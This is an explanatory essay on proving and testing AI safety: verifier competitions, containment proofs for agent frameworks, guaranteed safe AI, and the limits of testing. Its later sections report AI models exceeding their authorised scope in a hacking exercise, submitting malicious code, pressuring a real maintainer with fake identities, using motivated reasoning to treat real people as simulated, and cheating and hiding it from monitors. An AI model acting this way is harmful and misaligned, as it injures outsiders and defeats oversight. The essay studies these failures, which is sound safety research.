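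An annual competition tests how well this works. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had eleven teams and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

One of the new sets came from a trial of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won in 2026. Researchers gave it 60,000 questions about whether small changes to an image could change a network's classification. It settled about 95% of them within 1,000 seconds each. The share left unsettled ranged from 1.3% for one network to 14.3% for another. These networks had been specially trained to make guarantees against such changes possible, and they were not very accurate. The best classified 85% of ordinary test images correctly,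 and the verifier could guarantee a correct answer under small changes for only 60%.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. To see how this is possible, take a unit whose input z always lies between 1 and 2. The unit is always on, so it needs no splitting, but z also equals 1.5 + max(0, z − 1.5) − max(0, 1.5 − z), which contains two undetermined units. The general problem is NP-complete, but a particular network may be easy to check, especially if its designers want it to be.

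The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters. The 18 questions about it concerned changes to an image, from a single pixel to every pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are harder to verify. The competition's image-recognising transformers had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and were about 60% accurate. Llama-3.3-70B has roughly 920,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these. The properties checked in the competition are also much simpler than "never harm a human being".

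The verifiers need checking too. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 100 networks, made from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, designed to catch verifiers that give wrong answers. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct result and lose 150 for an incorrect one. Researchers used an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to build the second-placed verifier in two months, so the code we trust to check networks may already be partly written by AI. Even a correct verifier may reason about exact numbers while the computer running the network rounds them, and rounding can change the answer when the network is very close to the boundary between satisfying and violating a property.

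## Can an AI system be designed so that its safety can be proved?

Most tools for checking neural networks work on networks that are already trained. Engineers could instead build a system so that its safety is easy to prove. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, defended this approach in a comment on Andrew Dickson's critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

Yampolskiy holds that people could not prove a system safe even if they had built a safe one. In support, Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. That is a problem for proofs about an AI's effects on the physical world, but it matters much less for a proof that a program never sends data to the wrong address. Some researchers have started with proofs of this second kind.

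### Proving the barrier instead of the AI

A language model only produces text, so another program has to turn that text into actions such as sending an email or reading a file. This program, called an agentic framework, is ordinary software and far easier to analyse than the model. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove safety properties of the framework without assuming anything about the AI's goals or abilities. Their proof covers every action the AI could choose through the framework's interface, at any time, so it holds equally for a helpful assistant, a random number generator and a hostile superintelligence.

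Suppose a clinic's AI assistant can only wait or ask the framework to send a given text to a given address. The clinic wants data to go only to two listed addresses. The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The abstract model is a few lines long and keeps a record of the addresses that have received messages. If the AI asks to write to a listed address, the model sends the message and adds the address to the record. Otherwise it does nothing. The concrete model describes the real program, with its message queues, error handling and full log of texts.

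Moon and Varshney write the safety rule as a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state before a step, a is the AI's action, e is the resulting event and s′ is the state afterwards. Here Π is false only if e is a message to an unlisted address. The proof has four parts:

1. **The abstract model always obeys the rule.** If the address is listed, the message is allowed. If it is not, no message goes out. These two cases cover every possible address and text.
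2. **The two models start in matching states.** "Matching" means that the same addresses appear in both records, and at the start both records are empty.
3. **Each step keeps them matched.** If the states match and the AI takes some action, then whatever the concrete model does, the abstract model can respond to the same action with a corresponding event, and the new states match too.
4. **The rule carries over.** Whenever the abstract step obeys the rule, so does the concrete step.

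Parts 2 to 4 are called refinement. The soundness theorem combines them with part 1. For any AI and any sequence of actions it might choose, the models match at the start and after every step, so each step of the concrete model has a corresponding step in the abstract model. Because the abstract step obeys the rule, the concrete step does too. The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses its actions.

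Refinement can catch mistakes that testing would probably miss. Suppose the program compares only the beginning of each address with the list. If "records@clinic.example" is listed, the program will also send data to "records@clinic.example.net", which might belong to anyone. The abstract model does nothing when the AI requests that address, so part 3 fails and the proof checker rejects the program.

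Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework with four types of action. They proved that it reads files only inside one folder, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the verifier accepted them all. Checking each path through the framework took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

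The trusted base contains the rule, the definition of "matching", Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's choices to the framework. It also includes the assumption that the AI can affect the outside world only through the framework. It does not include the AI, its training or its prompts.

### What a verified barrier lets through

The clinic's rule is about addresses, so the proof doesn't depend on what the messages contain. The assistant could still send a doctor on the list the wrong dose for a patient. It could also persuade the doctor to add a new address to the list, then send data there without breaking the rule. Moon and Varshney accept that truthfulness, deception and manipulation are outside the method's scope.

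Other failures bypass the interface. If one of the approved tools can run any command on the computer, the AI can use it to send data without going through the framework, and the proof then guarantees very little. The proof also doesn't cover timing, hardware faults or bugs in the operating system. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that went undetected for nearly a decade and could give a program privileges it was not supposed to have. They recommend running the framework inside a conventional sandbox, which limits the damage from these lower-level faults.

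The rule can also be trivially true without anyone noticing. In one experiment, Moon and Varshney gave the AI a template for safety rules that had no entry for what a particular workflow did. When the AI could see the workflow's code, it left the nearest entry blank. A rule such as "every address in the log is on the list" is true of a log that is always empty, so Dafny accepted the proof. Three extra checks for poor specifications also missed the problem. When the AI could not see the code, it adapted the template to the workflow, and the rule was not trivially true.

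Containment verification answers part of the uncontainability argument. However capable the AI is, it cannot send a message to an unlisted address through the verified framework, because the proof covers everything it could try there. But the argument also relies on the fact that useful output can do harm, and the proof does not cover that harm. Narrowing the interface strengthens the guarantee but makes the AI less useful, as with any kind of isolation.

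There is good evidence that verified software can withstand human attackers. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers. The testers were not superintelligent, but if a proof is correct and its assumptions hold, even a superintelligent attacker cannot violate the proved property.

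### Guaranteed safe AI

To limit harm from what a permitted message says, a proof has to cover what happens after the message arrives. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods for this. Each has three components:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
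- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI decides when to run the pump that fills a water tank. The specification is that the water must never be more than 10 metres deep. According to the world model, the pump adds at most 0.3 metres a minute, nothing else adds water, and the gauge is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres. The AI sends a request to run the pump once a minute, and a gatekeeper program approves it only if the gauge reads 9.5 metres or less. The true depth is then at most 9.7 metres, so a minute later it is at most 10. If the water starts no more than 10 metres deep, the depth never exceeds 10 metres, whatever the AI requests.

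The world model here only sets limits wide enough to include what really happens. It does not predict the depth, and nobody needs to know exactly how much water was in the tank at the start. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation.

The guarantee depends on those limits being correct. If someone installs a pump that adds 0.5 metres a minute, the depth could reach 9.7 + 0.5 = 10.2 metres, although every step of the proof is still valid. A monitor that compares the gauge with the model could detect the change. After five minutes, the new pump would have added 2.5 metres, and the gauge would show a rise of at least 2.1. With the old pump, it would show at most 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. But if the tank was nearly full when the new pump started, it would overflow before the five minutes were up.

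Dalrymple and colleagues show how a safety guarantee can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification within the model for n steps, it meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a minute and ε is one in 100,000, the guaranteed probability is 0.99999^1,440, or about 98.6%, for a day, but only about 0.5% for a year. This is a lower limit, so the system might still be very safe over a year, but the proof would give little reason to think so. One remedy is to approve the AI for a short period and check it again with fresh data.

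"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier by how much safety each would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody understands to one formally derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read. The most ambitious specification would cover everything that people want in every situation. Engineers can mix levels, perhaps using a very exact model of a sensor with a much looser model of the people around it.

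### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proofs throughout the technology that a dangerous AI might use. It starts from proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The proposal would add hardware that runs only such code, and "provable contracts", devices that check a formal rule before allowing a physical action.

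They apply this to terrorists who use AI to create and release a virus. Computer chips would not run an uncertified AI, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. The terrorists would have to get past all these checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect that deployed AI systems would usually be ordinary code instead. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would then translate what it had learned into such code, with a proof. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because the great advantage of neural networks is in learning. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist, doubts that explicit programs will match machine learning at what it does best. If the programs fall short, competing developers will have a strong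 reason to keep using neural networks.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" in the title of their paper. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems. The completeness theorem implies that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

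For a fully described, finite computer this is correct, because a list of everything the computer can do would be a proof. But a proof can exist without anyone having found it, and the list might be far too long for anyone to write. The conclusion also does not carry over to the physical world, where our axioms are incomplete. A property might hold in our world but have no proof, because it fails in some imaginary world that also fits the axioms. The argument therefore gives a good reason to want proofs, but it does not show that every unproved system is unsafe.

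The plan also needs nearly universal adoption. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could secretly build its own factories without using any of the protected machines. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and said that the designs he had in mind required all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. He expected the period before that infrastructure was in place to be the most dangerous.

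### Can the world model be good enough?

Dickson argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This gave them confidence in the code but did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

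Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson discusses the proposal for DNA synthesis machines with a proof of safety. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, a computer would have to simulate the virus and the body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require data on the state of the body at the start. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

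A commenter on the essay objects that nobody proposed such a simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues had given the narrower example of a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Engineers could plausibly build one that refuses every sequence on a list. This defends Dalrymple and colleagues well, but a superintelligence might design a virus that is not on the list. Tegmark and Omohundro do ask for designs that are provably safe for humans, so Dickson's objection applies to their proposal.

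*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the point about measurements with sound over-approximation. As with the water tank, engineers may need to know only that a quantity stays below some limit. The paper also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was hard to model, but three imaginary springs approximated it well enough for the robot to beat most humans. This shows that a simple model can be very useful, but a safety guarantee also needs a proven limit on the model's errors, which this model lacked.

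Omohundro also answers that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary life. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Knowing the laws also doesn't guarantee being able to calculate with them. One of Omohundro's critics pointed out that nobody can work out in detail how water freezes from fundamental theory alone.

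Persuasion is the hardest case for over-approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. If the set leaves out a way in which a superintelligence could influence someone, the proof is unsound. If the set is wide enough to include anything a reader might do, some of those actions will be harmful, and the verifier must reject every message. A commenter on the reply to critics asks how anyone could find a useful set between these extremes, and there is no good answer yet for systems that talk freely to people.

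Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This may be true, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people cannot read. A safety proof also has to cover every route the AI could take, whereas a plan needs only one that works.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then debate the pump's maximum rate and monitor it. Hatfield-Dodds responds that writing down a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model fits reality, and would prefer that researchers work directly on identifying threats. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, though another critic disagrees, because the guarantee holds only if the model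 is right, and monitoring checks whether it is. Monitoring is inadequate only where the first sign of an error in the model is a disaster.

A correct proof that a machine is safe applies only if the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the DNA synthesiser in the laboratory has the same circuits as the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden additions. Someone would have to keep inspecting it. The problem is worse for an AI that people use over the internet, because they cannot see what is running on the remote computer.

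### Who decides what counts as harm?

Some specifications are easy to write. For example, "Nobody can log in without a valid password" is already close to one. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a rule against giving harmful advice is far harder to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases.

A specification could limit something measurable that usually goes with harm. For example, an AI that manages a care home might have to keep the number of emergency calls low. That number is normally a reasonable sign of how the residents are doing, but the AI could lower it by disconnecting the telephones. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring a specification that an AI can satisfy completely, after which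 it has no reason to push the measure further. This helps, but the AI could still satisfy the care home rule completely by disconnecting the telephones.

A conservative specification may work better. People can forbid a larger class of actions that is easier to define than harm, as the clinic did by forbidding all messages to unlisted addresses. But harm can come from actions that look innocent. In the comments on Dickson's essay, a programmer asks how anyone could prove that a program will never set off an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Each request to the server might be normal. Unless the verifier has a correct model of that server, it must either forbid all contact or take a risk.

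*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning against building superintelligence, says it is probably impossible even in principle to prove that a superintelligence will be good. That is a reasonable view of a specification as broad as "good", but it is not an argument against proving narrower properties, such as where data can go.

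### The British programme changes course

The largest test of guaranteed safe AI is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and transport under mathematical safety guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

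The programme has since narrowed in some ways and broadened in others. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it dropped a plan to fund a team developing specialised AI for writing models and proofs because general AI systems were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary skills. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports that £18 million moved from that plan to tools for building and checking formal models. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

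The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme says that a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead. Existing projects, including one on the supply of medicines, continue, but the main application is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. The programme ends in late 2027.

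ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason for these decisions, so they do not show that guarantees about the physical world are impossible, but they do mean that the boldest part of the proposal will be tested less. The new focus also fits the critics' view of where formal proof works best, since a firewall's job is much easier to specify than the effects of advice.

### AI now writes the proofs

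In their 2023 plan, Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing verifiable code and proving it correct the two really hard steps. Human experts had verified an entire small operating system, but only with enormous effort. Dickson doubted that AI would transform the field before superintelligence arrived, though he expected it to help with the proofs.

AI systems have since become extremely good at this work. Much of the evidence comes from Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a small program can check every step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). About 45% of them came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Anthropic has produced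 a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

AI can apply the same skills to software. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. Individuals can also do this kind of work without a large laboratory. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers.

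An overseer can leave the proofs to an untrusted AI as long as the checker is sound, so the objection that verification takes too much labour is much weaker. Even a small checker needs care, and Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect proof checker cannot establish whether a statement is the one people intended. The Xena Project illustrates this with a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

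Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the code covers only a weaker result. Similarly, GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's December papers on four-dimensional spheres include a Lean proof that one exotic sphere exists, but also state that there are infinitely many.

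Reading the statement of a theorem can be a big job. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a mistake would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

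Safety specifications lack this protection when the mistake makes them too weak. A weaker rule is usually easier to prove, as the rule about an empty log was. For example, a rule for a compression program might require that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies this rule without compressing anything. An AI that is good at finding proofs will find one for such a rule very quickly, and the proof will not show that the rule is useless.

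Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and so will have to examine them carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI can help with this too, by finding cases in which two proposed specifications give different results. For the clinic, it might compare "send data only to listed addresses" with a stricter rule that also stops the assistant from asking anyone to change the list. Only the stricter rule forbids the message that persuades a doctor to add an address. An untrustworthy AI might not report that case, so it would be wise to ask several systems and to have people look as well. Once someone has found the case, the clinic still has to decide which rule it wants.

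## What can testing and monitoring establish when proof is missing?

Nobody has a proof, or even an exact specification, for most of what people want from a language model. Developers instead test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Both can provide good evidence about how often a system fails, but a clean record supports a weaker conclusion than many people expect.

### What a million clean tests are worth

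Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets in use, and testers try it in n of those situations, chosen independently at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the testers can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is large, this gives

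p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system passes a million tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a billion actions. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion actions would take three billion clean tests. Raising the confidence to 99% for the same limit would take only about 1.5 times as many tests, because the limit after n clean tests rises from about 3/n to about 4.6/n. The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero.

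The formula assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. It also assumes that the tests are independent, but repeating one test a thousand times may give little more information than running it once. The hardest assumption to meet is that the test conditions resemble those in actual use. For example, a million tests without a failure on dry roads put no limit on how often a car will fail in snow.

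### A system that can tell tests from use

A policy might always act safely when it detects a test and otherwise fail with probability b. If it detects a share s of the tests, its failure rate in testing is (1 − s)b. Since n clean tests show only that this rate is at most 3/n, b could be as high as 3/[(1 − s)n]. The table gives the results for a million clean tests, assuming the policy never mistakes real use for a test.

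| Share of tests detected | Highest failure rate in use not ruled out | Failures in a billion actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.0006% | 6,000 |
| 99% | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 3 million |
| All | No limit | No limit |

The evidence from testing weakens only slightly if the AI detects half of the tests, but it becomes useless if the AI detects nearly all of them, and running more tests then helps very little.

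Training could produce such a policy by accident, without any plan to deceive anyone, if developers corrected misbehaviour mostly in situations that looked like tests. A system that behaves well only while people can stop it needs to recognise just that condition, so it may not need to be good at recognising tests in general.

A model might also behave worse in a test than in use because it thinks nothing in the test is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that someone is testing its alignment, from simulation awareness, in which it thinks its surroundings are artificial. Evaluation awareness may make the results look too good, while simulation awareness may make them look too bad.

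### How often models recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. Given one from an evaluation and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the evaluation about 83% of the time. People scored 92%, and guessing would score 50%.

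That experiment measured what models can do when asked, but they may raise the possibility of a test much less often on their own. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic deployed in June 2026, suspected an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of the hacking exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues gave it. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. More recent Claude models recognized the tests much more often.

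Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility that it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

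Simulation awareness seems to be rising too, at least in OpenAI's models. In the same hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in 24% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 89%. They were right, but models also make this claim during real work, when it is false. OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it is.

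### A hacking exercise that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the models had access to the real internet and that the developers' filters against hacking were off. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do.

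In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project there unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake identities to press the person who runs the project to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer publicly warned that the code was malicious. The model explained the problem away as an "honest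 mistake" and kept trying until it reached its text limit.

The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

The behaviour began on July 25. On July 28, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test computer, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The team caught this through general security monitoring, as AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

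AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of an isolated environment. Some of the instructions also mistakenly put the intended route off limits. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with such instructions. The mistakes do not fully explain its conduct, because in some runs it acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it saw no clear need to tell models with alignment training to do so.

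Anthropic had also investigated similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Its tests before release had given no warning of them. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and as more aligned than that of other developers' models, though it noted occasional reckless actions. Anthropic admits in its September 2026 report on the incidents that it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The tests did not resemble use, which would have been a problem even if no model could recognise a test.

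### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI recreated the most serious run to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from shortly before the model submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as fictional. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the agent was on the live internet.

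Starting from each version, the model either continued for up to 50 turns or was asked direct questions about the maintainer. A simulator generated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. If its true rate were below 89%, this result would happen less than 5% of the time, so a small sample can show that a behaviour is common. When the researchers added a section that told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

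Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

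A developer can easily ask a model a million questions about right and wrong, but perfect answers would be weak evidence of how the model behaves ten hours into a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to check this.

### Reasoning towards a convenient conclusion

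When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave arguments that the person was part of the exercise. The researchers listed 15 such arguments that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was planted, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence of an artificial world, although 2026 was the actual year.

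All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fictional, which would have allowed the model to continue. Less capable Claude models used fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain the pattern. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer fictional as its attack went on. To check whether new evidence justified this, the researchers had another model review what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 runs. The evidence pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, pointed neither way in six, and supported a link in only one.

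Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but say their evidence is indirect. Anthropic found a similar bias in one of its incidents. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published malicious software in a public library of Python programs, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic showed the same observations one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

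### Why did newer models attack less?

To find out how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
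| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a clean record, but it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 4.8 might fail more often in longer tests, because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs. Opus 5.5 has the best record, but its 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 exercises. If the attempts were independent, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If the three attempts at an exercise always end the same way, the runs amount to only 100 tests, and the rate could be as high as 3%.

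The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test.

There is evidence for both readings. Anthropic tested models for biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of their training, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of bias among its released models. Adding more alignment exercises to the training also reduced the bias, though the company could not identify a single root cause. In favour of AISI's reading, the newer models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspected this generally did not attack.

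Suppose a newer model never attacks when it suspects a test, but otherwise attacks in about 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. It would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to bring its attack rate down to 1%, the rate for Opus 5. If it suspected a test less often than that, training would have to explain part of the improvement. But a model may recognise a test without writing so, so reading its reasoning isn't enough to measure how often it suspects one.

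The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's replication of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement was much larger in AISI's exercises, where the two newer models attempted delivery in 1% of runs or fewer.

In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so the models might have behaved better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing when its surroundings were real, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model writes that its surroundings are simulated.

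### How reliable is written reasoning?

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without reading it. The written reasoning can show that a model considered harm, misread its instructions or gave up because of an obstacle. But it comes from the system overseers are trying to check, so they need another way to confirm it.

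It is also incomplete, since models in the replays mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Readers may not see the model's own words, because developers sometimes provide only a summary written by another model. Between 15% and 45% of transcripts with summarised reasoning contained text refusing to continue. The researchers think these refusals came from the summarising model, so an overseer who relied on the summaries could have wrongly believed that the agent had expressed objections.

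Anthropic made a related mistake in July, when it reported that Claude had attacked real systems because Claude apparently believed they were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

Follow-up questions have the same weakness. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in another AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

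Developers also use other AI systems to read a model's reasoning and flag problems. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its past incidents, and they caught all but one, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was possible. A monitor that judges actions by their effects should be harder to mislead in this way, but it must still distinguish real effects from simulated ones.

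### What a model's internals add

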